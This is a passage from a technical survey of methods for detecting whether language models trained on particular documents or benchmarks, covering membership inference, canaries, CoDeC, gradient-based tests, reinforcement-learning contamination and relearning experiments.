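An outsider would not have the exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the test with weaker references. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

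| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss score) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |
| The model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Scores computed without a reference did little better than chance. The zlib score, which did best in OLMo-Detect, had an AUC of 0.517, Min-K% had 0.527 and Min-K%++ had 0.559. This supports the suspicion that such scores mostly measure how difficult a text is. The reference ratio did find a trace in the same documents, so the failure of the other scores does not mean that the model retained none.

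### How many accusations would be correct

The share of flagged documents that are members also depends on how common members are. If 10% of 10,000 documents are members, the reference ratio with the exact twin flags 38 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so only about 30% of the flagged documents are members. If half the documents were members, that share would be 79%. If only 0.2% were members, which is close to the share of the training sequence that the researchers replaced, it would be 0.8%.

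Two changes improve these odds. The first accounts for averages being less reliable over short or erratic texts. Banaei and colleagues divided each document's reference ratio by its standard error, which they estimated from how much the difference varied from token to token. With this standardised ratio, they caught 8.8% of members at the same false-positive rate.

The second change is to set a separate threshold for each kind of document. ArXiv papers had the highest scores even when they were not in the training data, so a single threshold was too strict for everything else. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio detected 16.5% of members and the standardised ratio 31.4%. At the 31.4% rate, about 78% of accusations in the example above would be correct.

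Most of the improvement came from shorter texts. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect of training was nearly the same for both, but the posts' scores varied less. Surprisal can therefore identify many individual short, formulaic documents if the tester has an almost perfect reference and a good supply of similar non-members. When the reference was the model from before mid-training, separate thresholds caught less than 3% of members.

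### Why a collection is easier

Averaging over several documents removes much of the variation. With 13 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0309 ÷ √13, or 0.0086, so the expected difference of 0.0221 is about 2.6 standard errors. That is usually enough to distinguish it from chance. When the researchers compared groups of 20 members with groups of 20 non-members, the AUC rose to 0.990.

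Dataset inference tests a collection as a whole. It suits a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its archive, or a researcher who suspects that a whole benchmark was in the training data. It can't establish which documents the developer used.

The figure of 13 pairs also depends on a fair comparison group, since an unfair one can be badly misleading. ArXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token compared with the twin, more than the extra 0.0232 from inserting a paper. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066.

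Low surprisal can reflect familiarity with a type of document rather than exposure to a particular one. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with unseen Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more documents makes this error worse, because averaging reduces random variation but not the systematic difference between the two types of document.

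### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers more than once, and the effect on log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

Detecting most of the papers therefore took between four and eight copies of each. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because each group had only about 100 pairs and one or two high-scoring non-members determined the threshold. Still, they suggest that popular works, which appear on many websites, are much easier to detect than obscure ones. The need for several copies also makes a positive result harder to interpret, since the copies may have come from many places.

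Some of the text that the researchers inserted into the new training data was Wikipedia text that the model had already seen during pretraining. Its log-probability rose by 0.0164 nats per token relative to similar text that the model had also seen before. For new Wikipedia pages, the rise was about 0.018. The two groups contained different pages, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives little reason to think that the size of the change after one exposure could distinguish old text from new.

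Testing only the finished model also hides how much it forgot during training. Banaei and colleagues examined versions saved throughout training and found that the model had forgotten a great deal, even though documents from early in the stage were about as detectable at the end as later ones. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates raised log-probability by 0.084 nats per token at their peak, but only 21% of that gain survived to the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 had a peak gain of just 0.022, of which 82% survived. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018.

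The two trends cancelled out because the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model, fell steadily to zero. Early documents therefore left a stronger trace than late ones, but it had longer to fade. With a different training schedule, either early or late documents could end up with the stronger trace.

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so the researchers put both their model and its twin through Ai2's full post-training process. The average effect kept 89% of its size, but individual documents became harder to identify, with the AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697. The largest losses were among the documents that had been easiest to detect, such as Stack Exchange posts, for which the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745. A pair's difference before post-training correlated only weakly with its difference afterwards (0.32), so post-training evidently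 changes which documents a tester can identify.

These results come from one small model, and the inserted documents came late in its training, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. In both training and scoring, each document came at the start of a block of text, which may have made detection easier. On the other hand, the reference ratio is not the best possible test, since combining it with Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816. The combined test still caught only 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

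### Can such a test prove that a model trained on a document?

To convince a court that a developer trained a model on a particular document, an author needs a test with a known false-positive rate. This is the chance that the test would be positive if the model had trained on everything except that document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference cannot meet this requirement for a commercial model. Measuring the rate would require training otherwise identical models without the document, which outsiders cannot do.

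Measuring how often the test flags other documents does not solve the problem, even if those documents are certainly non-members. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document that has a 50% chance of getting a low loss from a model that never saw it, while every other unseen document always gets a high loss. A test that treats low loss as proof of membership would produce no false positives on the other documents, but it would wrongly flag this one for about half of the models that never saw it.

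Authors could instead compare a published work with their own unpublished drafts, as some researchers have proposed for dataset inference. But a final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" lower surprisal, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

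Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged samples that were not in the training data but closely resembled one that was. They pointed out that a developer could use these errors to discredit the evidence before a judge or jury. The spillover measured in the OLMo 2 experiment is an example of the same problem in a language model, and it occurred even though the affected documents were not near-copies of the inserted ones.

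Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from a test whose false-positive rate follows from the author's own random choice. Before publishing an article, for instance, the author picks one string at random from a long list and hides it in the page's code, where a program that collects web pages will find it but readers will not. This string is known as a canary. Later, the author ranks all the strings on the list by how surprising the model finds them. If the author treats a place among the k least surprising as proof, and the list has N strings, then

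false-positive rate ≤ k / N

With 1,000 possible strings, a canary among the ten least surprising is evidence with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. If the canary had no influence on the training data, the model's ranking does not depend on which string the author chose, and at most ten of the 1,000 can rank in the top ten. The author doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it or writes about it.

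The same reasoning applies to held-out twins. Suppose an author writes 13 pairs of articles, flips a coin to decide which article in each pair to publish, and keeps the others private. If the published articles had no influence on the training data, each has a 50% chance of being the less surprising of its pair, even if one of the two is easier to predict. The chance that at least 11 of the 13 published articles are the less surprising ones is then 1.1%. Ordinary articles can influence other writers, while canaries are designed not to, so this version is safest when the researchers control the training data, as Banaei and colleagues did.

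Either test can have a low false-positive rate and still detect nothing. The OLMo 2 experiment included 200 pairs of artificial texts, such as random tokens and shuffled passages. Even with the exact twin as a reference, the AUC was only 0.645, because the scores for some of these texts were unstable. An author would probably need to repeat a canary on many pages or use several canaries.

Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, in which the author's software slightly favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model that trains on enough watermarked text starts to favour the same words. The other is extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and unusual passage. Extraction is persuasive evidence that the passage was in the training data in some form, but the deletion experiments in the first section showed that the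 model may not have seen that exact text.

For open models, the OLMo 2 results partly answer the objection that nobody can train the necessary comparison model. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order performed almost as well as the exact twin, and the coin flips soundly tested whether insertion had any effect. A commercial developer could run the same experiment on its own model. Outsiders can use canaries, but only for work they have not yet published.

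## Showing related text or training further: tests for contaminated datasets

A researcher can't go back and hide canaries in a 2021 benchmark that a model may have already trained on. But another kind of test is possible because a benchmark contains hundreds of similar items. A model that has never seen the dataset can learn from a few items what the rest are like, such as how long the questions are, what vocabulary they use and what kind of problem to expect. If the model trained on the dataset, it has already learned these things, and more examples should help it less. Researchers have tested this idea both by putting examples in the prompt and by training the model on them.

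Most of these tests compare a model with itself, before and after it receives the extra text, so they need no reference model. This comparison also removes much of the effect of an item's difficulty, because an item that is easy to predict is easy both times.

### CoDeC: adding another item from the same dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, put the examples in the prompt. Their test, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), has four steps:

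1. Give the model an item on its own and record the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Pick another item from the same dataset at random, put it before the first one, and record the average log-probability of the original item's tokens again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.
4. Repeat this for the other items. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the result is negative:

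CoDeC score = number of items whose log-probability fell / number of items

The invented figures below show five items from one dataset, scored by a model that has never seen it and by a model that trained on it.

| Item | Unfamiliar model: alone | After another item | Change | Trained model: alone | After another item | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.95 | +0.15 | −1.20 | −1.25 | −0.05 |
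| 2 | −1.80 | −1.86 | −0.06 | −1.05 | −1.12 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −2.40 | −2.05 | +0.35 | −1.40 | −1.38 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −1.52 | +0.08 | −0.95 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −1.90 | +0.10 | −1.15 | −1.21 | −0.06 |

The unfamiliar model scores 20%, because only item 2 became less likely, and the trained model scores 80%. The score uses only the direction of each change, so the large gain on item 3 counts the same as the small gain on item 4. Five items are far too few for a real test. A score of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 items and just over 1 point with 1,000. Zawalski and colleagues used 1,000 items from most datasets and averaged each item's change over five random choices of context. They also ignored the first ten tokens of each item, where the switch from one text to another has the most effect.

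Zawalski and colleagues suggest that useless context lowers the probabilities, rather than leaving them unchanged, because it disrupts sequences that the model has memorised. They give two examples from Pythia 1.4B. The model had not trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and putting a problem about ticket prices before one about the number of boys and girls in a class made most tokens of the second problem more likely. It had trained on physics abstracts from arXiv, and putting an abstract about trapped ions before one about trapping atoms made nearly every token of the second abstract less likely.

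### Separating very different datasets

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose developers had published the training data. For each model, they scored eight to ten parts of the training data and a range of datasets not used in its training. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for average surprisal, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the zlib score. These AUCs are for classifying whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the previous section's AUCs for single documents.

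The two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The training data included Wikipedia, computer code and arXiv papers. The unseen data included newer benchmarks, news articles, Amazon reviews, recently digitised books and a log file from one of the researchers' computers. Das and colleagues showed that a method that uses only the text, without using the model, can easily separate groups with different dates or sources. Zawalski and colleagues compared CoDeC with three scores based on surprisal, but not with a text-only method.

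Other results are harder to explain this way, because they show the CoDeC score for the same text changing as a model trains. The researchers trained four models further on datasets chosen from a set of ten, some of them new to the model. The score for the chosen dataset rose above 90% every time. They also examined saved versions of OLMo 7B from throughout its training. All scores began near 50%, since context has no consistent effect on an untrained model. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the scores for the training datasets rose sharply, while those for unseen datasets settled near their final values.

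### Familiar items or a familiar kind of text?

The OLMo result also suggests that the score mainly reflects whether the model has learned what a type of text, such as arXiv papers or Reddit posts, is generally like. At step 10,000, the scores were already close to their final values, even though the model was only about 2% of the way through training and had probably not yet read most of the documents that the researchers were testing.

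An experiment with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, supports this interpretation. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a Pythia model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores for MMLU questions the model had never seen. Similarly, in the OLMo 2 experiment in the previous section, training on some arXiv papers made others easier to predict. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, and they describe CoDeC as a measure of how far a model relies on patterns particular to a dataset.

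One result, however, suggests that CoDeC may detect particular items in some conditions, though this is only one case. A Qwen 2.5 model, apparently a small version with 1.5 billion parameters, had a CoDeC score of 100% on GSM8K's training questions and only 27% on its test questions. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training questions and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of problem, so familiarity with the style can't explain the gap. The result may differ from the MMLU experiment because the Pythia model was trained further on a single dataset, whereas Qwen was trained on GSM8K along with a vast amount of other text.

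Maths competitions publish new problems every year, which allows another comparison within the same type of text. For six models, median scores were 5 to 15 percentage points higher on problems from before the model's training cutoff than on later ones. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but this gap is much smaller than the one between seen and unseen datasets in the main experiment. Differences in the kind of text probably caused part of that larger gap.

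A tester can look for the same contrast by writing new questions in the benchmark's format. If the model scores as high on the new questions as on the published ones, it is familiar with the format. If it scores much lower on the new questions, it was probably trained on the published ones or close variants of them.

### When unseen data scores high

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but a few approached 60%. The highest-scoring ones included Amazon reviews, news articles and a book of colonial memoirs. Models trained on web pages and old books have already been trained on plenty of similar text, so these datasets gave them less new information.

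A dataset's diversity can also raise its score. If the items have little in common, a random item doesn't help the model predict the next one and may distract it, as irrelevant sentences did in the experiments on prompts. A mixture of four unrelated sources, including GSM8K and a meeting transcript, scored between 37% and 57%, depending on the model, although each source scored below 20% on its own. A dataset made of one text repeated many times always scored 0%, even if the model had trained on that text, because the context already contained the text the model had to predict.

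The model can also cause a false alarm. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its developers had trained it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it tended to end the text and start a conversation or a chain of thought. Its confidence in an item fell even when the added text was identical to that item. Before trusting a high score, a tester should therefore run CoDeC on text that can't be in the model's training data. Comparing several models on the same dataset also helps, because an unusually diverse dataset should score high for all of them.

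### Rephrased and related questions

A developer can train on a benchmark without using its exact words. The training data may include reworded or translated questions, or similar ones written by another model. A search for long passages shared with the benchmark would miss many of these, but training on them could still inflate the model's score.

CoDeC suits this problem because it doesn't depend on exact wording. Zawalski and colleagues had a GPT model rephrase benchmark questions, then trained Pythia 1.4B on one version and tested it on the other. The CoDeC score clearly rose whichever version the model trained on, and it stayed high when they cut the test questions to a quarter of their length. Training on MMLU slightly raised the scores for other question-and-answer benchmarks but not for books.

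The same property makes a positive result ambiguous. A model could get a high score whether its developer copied the test, paraphrased it or bought thousands of similar practice problems. The difference matters a great deal to someone accusing the developer of cheating, but it may not matter much to someone choosing a benchmark, since in each case the benchmark result may exaggerate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

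Changing a benchmark's answers before training on it can hide contamination from other tests. In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on six benchmarks after replacing the original answers with step-by-step reasoning. They tried five detection methods, including Min-K% and a test of whether the model assigns higher probability to a dataset's published order than to a shuffled one. None reliably detected the contamination.

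The methods also disagreed about commercial models. In a multiple-choice quiz on GSM8K's test questions, Claude 3 Sonnet picked the original wording over altered versions 91% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions. But when Samuel and colleagues gave it the beginnings of ten questions, it reproduced none of the endings. When asked which question came next in the dataset, it was right 16% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. The quiz may have overestimated exposure, because altered sentences often sound less natural than the originals, and a model can spot them without having seen either. These experiments predate CoDeC, which has not been tested in an equivalent way with rewritten answers.

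### A survey of released models

Zawalski and colleagues also ran CoDeC on more than 40 recent models, most of which have secret training data. Most scores on popular benchmarks were well below 80%. A few came close, including those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Devstral-Small on the 2025 AIME, and a Qwen3 reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. On each of three other benchmarks, one model stood out from the rest. The researchers suggest partial leaks or extensive training on similar material as explanations, but the scores can't distinguish between the two.

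Several models had high CoDeC scores on the problems in MATH-500, but all of them had fairly low scores on its solutions. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, most models had similar scores for the training and test questions. Zawalski and colleagues infer from this that developers other than Qwen's made little effort to remove overlaps with the test questions. But two sets of questions in the same style would also get similar scores if CoDeC mainly measured familiarity with that style.

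The largest models generally had the lowest scores. One Llama-Nemotron model with 8 billion parameters looked somewhat contaminated on several benchmarks, while the largest model in the family scored no more than 20% on any of them. The researchers attribute this to large models relying less on memorised patterns, even for questions they have seen. If so, a low score from a large model is weak evidence that its training data was clean. The largest model in the main validation had 56 billion parameters, so nobody has checked the method on larger models whose training data is known.

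### Training on text the model has not seen

Further training can replace the examples in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, train a model on a small set of texts that it can't have seen, such as Wikipedia pages about events after its release. They measure the perplexity of the document in question before and after this training:

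fine-tuned score deviation = score before training − score after training

Suppose one page's perplexity falls from 12 to 9, and another's falls from 10 to 9.8. The first page has a deviation of 3 and the second 0.2, so the test classifies the first as a non-member and the second as a member. The same calculation works with Min-K% or the zlib score in place of perplexity.

On WikiMIA, this method raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.92 for LLaMA 7B, and about 100 unseen texts were enough for most of the improvement. But the non-members in WikiMIA and the texts used for the extra training all describe recent events, so the model may simply have become better at predicting pages about 2023. To check this, the researchers deleted the dates or changed every year to 2023. They also tested the method on the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia.

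| Test documents | AUC of perplexity alone | AUC of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| WikiMIA without dates | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| WikiMIA with every year changed to 2023 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| The Pile, average of 20 kinds of text | 0.503 | 0.625 |

Removing the dates halved the improvement, from 0.28 to 0.14. Other signs of a page's age remained, such as the names of people and events, so the score of 0.76 is probably still too high. The Pile gives a fairer comparison because its training and held-out documents come from the same sources. The method's AUC of 0.625 there suggests that it detects some effect of exposure, but not enough to judge most individual documents.

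Another result from the same study supports this interpretation. When the extra training used a random mixture of members and non-members, the AUC on WikiMIA was only 0.68, even though the non-members in the mixture should still have taught the model something about other non-members. Most of the improvement evidently required training on one group alone, which would also teach the model whatever else distinguished that group.

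### Training on the benchmark itself

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, train the model once through the whole benchmark. Instead of surprisal, they examine embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each item in the model's final layer. Training should rearrange the embeddings of unfamiliar items more than those of familiar ones. They measure the similarity of two items from the distance between their embeddings:

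similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ equal to 1, each pair of items contributes

similarity before training × absolute change in squared distance

If training moves two items from a squared distance of 0.5 to 0.8, the pair contributes 0.61 × 0.3, or 0.18. The same increase in a pair that started at a squared distance of 2.0 contributes only 0.04. The kernel divergence score adds up the contributions of all the pairs, divides by the square root of the total similarity before training, and reverses the sign, so a higher score means more contamination.

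To test the score, the researchers mixed seen and unseen documents in proportions from 0% to 100%. They then measured how well the score ranked the mixtures, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect order. The correlation averaged 0.990 across WikiMIA and two similar benchmarks, but plain perplexity did almost as well, at 0.966. Each mixture contained at least 700 documents, so even a small average difference between the seen and unseen groups will put the mixtures in the right order. That difference might come from the model's exposure to the seen documents, or from the groups' dates or subject matter.

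The average correlation was 0.944 on six kinds of text from the Pile. This is better evidence that the score responds to exposure, because the seen and unseen documents come from the same sources. The amount of training also matters, as it did when Zhou measured relearning. The score's linear correlation with contamination fell from 0.993 with one pass through WikiMIA to 0.643 with four, perhaps because the unseen documents had become familiar too.

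Choi and colleagues then used the score to rank 11 real benchmarks for each of 13 models. The table shows each benchmark's average rank and number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank (1 = most contaminated) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
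| MMLU, professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

The ranking follows size almost exactly, with smaller benchmarks appearing more contaminated. There are two likely reasons. One pass through a larger benchmark involves more training updates, which move the embeddings further. The sum over pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, while its divisor grows only linearly. The earlier experiments avoided this problem by keeping the number of documents fixed for each dataset. The ranking of real benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of contamination, and testers who use this score should compare samples of equal size. Scores are also not comparable between models, so even if a model had seen none of the 11 benchmarks, one would still rank as the most contaminated.

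### Measuring what training would change

A gradient describes how much, and in which direction, training on a text would change each of a model's weights. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradient for a document without updating the model. They expect training on a familiar document to cause smaller changes, concentrated in fewer weights. For each part of the model, they record eight features that describe how large the changes are, where the largest ones fall and how concentrated they are. They then train a small classifier on labelled examples to tell from these features whether a document was in the model's training data.

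The classifier was trained on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.99 on WikiMIA and three similar datasets of papers and books, in which dates or sources separate members from non-members. On MIMIR, a harder benchmark drawn from the Pile, the AUC was about 0.9 for computer code, but 0.63 to 0.65 for Wikipedia pages and only 0.57 to 0.59 for general web pages.

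Like the word classifiers that Das and colleagues built, the method learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up any difference between the two groups. Deleting the years from WikiMIA lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.84. A classifier trained on arXiv papers and tested on WikiMIA scored 0.66, and the reverse scored 0.68. If the method had mainly learned how familiarity affects gradients, it should have transferred better. Fine-tuned score deviation transferred even less well, at 0.52 and 0.58, so extra training barely helps when the training text differs in kind from the text being tested.

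*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) applies one gradient update in the opposite direction from normal training, which makes the correct answer to a question less likely. It compares the model's surprisal, the logit of the answer and the internal activations before and after the update. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to decide whether the model had trained on the question and answer. Across three models and three sets of questions, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to above 0.99.

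These are the highest figures for any of the training-based tests, but the experiment was the easiest. The researchers had trained the models until they strongly memorised the members. The non-members were either facts from after the model's original training or questions paired with wrong answers. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting whether an answer was recent or false, without detecting whether the model had seen it.

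The update also contributed little. With Llama 3.2 1B on WikiMIA, the full set of measurements gave an AUC of 0.960, and the measurements taken before the update gave 0.950 on their own. On average, the update changed the surprisal of members and non-members by almost the same amount (0.302 and 0.300 on a scale from 0 to 1). The activations of members moved slightly further than those of non-members overall, but less along one randomly chosen direction. Ranjan and colleagues say in one part of the paper that members drift less and in another that they drift more, so the expected direction of the effect is unclear.

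### Contamination from reinforcement learning

Benchmark questions can also enter a model's training late, during reinforcement learning. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the model writes its own solutions, and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. The model doesn't learn to predict the question or a published solution, so measuring surprisal may not detect this training.

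Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for a different sign. They expect reinforcement learning to fix a model on one line of reasoning for each problem that it practised. Their test, Self-Critique, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to solve the problem, always choosing its most likely next token, and record the entropy of its prediction at each token.
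2. Show the model its own solution, ask for a different one, and record the entropies again.
3. Compare the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the model has probably practised the problem.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sequences have the same pattern, and reduces it if the solutions differ in length:

score = cosine similarity × (length of shorter solution / length of longer solution)

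Two sequences with a cosine similarity of 0.9 score 0.9 if the solutions are equally long, but 0.45 if one is twice as long as the other.

The researchers added half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME to a larger set of maths problems for reinforcement learning and held out the other half. Members and non-members came from the same exams, so the comparison is much fairer than in most of the studies above. They also ran separate experiments with two kinds of logic puzzle. The new method's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math 7B. Perplexity was close to chance at 0.51 and 0.53, and the best earlier method reached 0.59 and 0.54.

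These results are promising but imprecise. Each AIME experiment compared only 15 practised problems with 15 others, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. A model might also repeat its reasoning because a problem has only one natural solution, or because the first solution is in its context. Earlier sections described models that kept their first choice more often when it was shown to them.

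Memorisation from pretraining may also interfere. Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test questions into the reinforcement learning of a small Qwen model, which had probably seen many of them during pretraining. Self-Critique worked much better when they kept only the questions that showed the least sign of earlier exposure, but not when they kept a random selection of the same size. The test is therefore most useful for problems published after a model's pretraining ended, because any contamination is then more likely to come from reinforcement learning.

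## Relearning speed as evidence of forgotten or suppressed knowledge

The tests for contaminated datasets check whether a model has little left to learn from a text. Further training can also reveal knowledge that a model no longer shows. If a model can't answer a question but learns the answer unusually quickly, it may have kept some of what it learned in earlier training.

Psychologists have applied this reasoning to people since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published a study of his own memory. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, let time pass, and measured how much less effort he needed to learn the same lists again. This reduction is the savings:

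savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) / effort the first time

A list that takes 20 readings to learn and 14 to relearn later has savings of 30%. Zhou notes that savings can reveal memories that recall and recognition tests miss.

Ebbinghaus knew how long the first learning had taken, but a tester who receives a finished language model has to estimate how quickly the model would learn the fact if it had never seen it. The less accurate this estimate is, the weaker the evidence from a fast recovery.

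### Three training histories for the same fact

Zhou's experiment on Myrorak and zoridium makes this estimate by giving copies of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, different histories. Zhou wrote 576 invented facts, each with eight possible answers, and rejected any candidate fact whose right answer the model already ranked first. The main results come from 192 facts that Zhou set aside until the method was final.

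| History | What the copy trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

Each fact's history varied across copies, so differences in difficulty between facts cancelled out. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps of this stream, Zhou taught each copy the right answer with two new sentences and tested it with differently worded questions.

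The measure is the log-odds of the right answer:

L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to the eight possible answers. A model that is guessing has a p of 1/8 and an L of −1.95, and L reaches 0 when p is 0.5. Zhou calculated how much L had risen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, averaged these gains, and subtracted the control copy's average from the learned copy's.

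The difference averaged 0.177 nats. It was between 0.16 and 0.21 in each of three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all three. A gain of 0.177 nats raises the odds by 19%, which would move a probability of 50% to 54%. The learned copy saved about 0.7 training updates, roughly 18% of the number the model needed to reach a probability of 90% on facts it had never seen. This percentage is less certain because it compares different facts, and in one run its confidence interval included zero.

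The control copy had seen both the name and the answer, so familiarity with either word can't explain the difference. Practising questions about Myrorak's element might still have helped the learned copy. But the copy with the wrong history had the same practice and relearned no faster than the control, with an average difference of −0.002 nats. Practice is therefore an unlikely explanation, though interference from the wrong answer could have cancelled out a small benefit from it.

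The main limitation is that the learned copy had only partly forgotten the facts. It began relearning 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead, a larger gap than the savings themselves. When Zhou compared facts with equal starting levels, the learned copy still had an advantage of 0.22 to 0.26 nats. Zhou also tried to remove the initial gap by overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate. This reduced the gap to about 0.09 nats, but the model's perplexity on the stream rose to about 1,900, so the model no longer worked as a language model.

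The timing of the test can reverse the result. Before the stream of new facts, the same calculation gave −4.89 nats, because the learned copy still knew the answers and had little room to improve. From step 50 to step 250, the result stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats. A tester who looks only at the size of the gain could therefore mistake a fact the model knows well for one it never learned.

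The effect is also too small to identify which individual facts the model had learned before. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that the difference between the copies had a standard deviation across facts of about 0.6 to 1.0 nats, several times the average difference, so many facts must have shown no savings. The experiment is good evidence that earlier learning can leave a trace specific to a fact, at least in one small model, but a tester would need many facts to detect it.

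### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

A model can stop giving an answer because a newer fact displaces it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, about 69% of the answers in 54 failed cases gave the fact the model had learned most recently. The older fact can still be in the weights at that point but may not stay there indefinitely.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed both stages of this process. They trained small models on an artificial language whose sentences come from four levels of rules. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much as one idea can be worded in several ways. They then continued training on sentences that used only three of the six.

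The models quickly stopped using the deleted rules, whose share of the output fell from 50% to nearly zero, but they could still interpret them. When a sentence contained a deleted expansion, a model's internal activations were almost the same as for a permitted expansion with the same meaning, and the model predicted the next symbol equally well. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

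Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how each change accumulates. The training data consistently push the model away from the deleted rules, so its weights move steadily in one direction. Nothing in the data pushes it to lose its understanding of them, but random variation between batches of training text gradually shifts the weights. For a learning rate η and t updates,

steady movement ∝ η × t

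random movement ∝ η × √t

If the learning rate is ten times lower, suppression should take ten times as many updates, but the loss of understanding should take a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

To test relearning, the researchers resumed training on the full set of rules at different points during the restricted training. When they did this soon after the models stopped using the deleted rules, the models relearned those at the upper three levels much faster than a new model could learn them. The advantage shrank as the restricted training went on. By the last point tested, the models relearned only the top-level rules faster than a new model, and took longer on the others. This test used a single training run.

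The lowest-level rules were an exception throughout, because a new model learns them within very few updates, while the suppressed model first has to undo its training against them. Relearning also began to slow before the models' understanding had faded, because further training kept making the deleted rules less probable. Relearning can therefore be slower because the training suppressed the knowledge more strongly, even if no less of it remains.

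Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with about 34 million parameters that had learned both English and French. After about 100 updates on English alone, the model had largely stopped writing French, but recovered its earlier level almost immediately when French returned to the training data. After 1,000 or more updates on English, relearning French took much longer, nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English to learn French for the first time.

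The English-only model also learned French with less training than a model with random weights. Anyone who used the random model as the baseline would mistake this general advantage for prior knowledge of French.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

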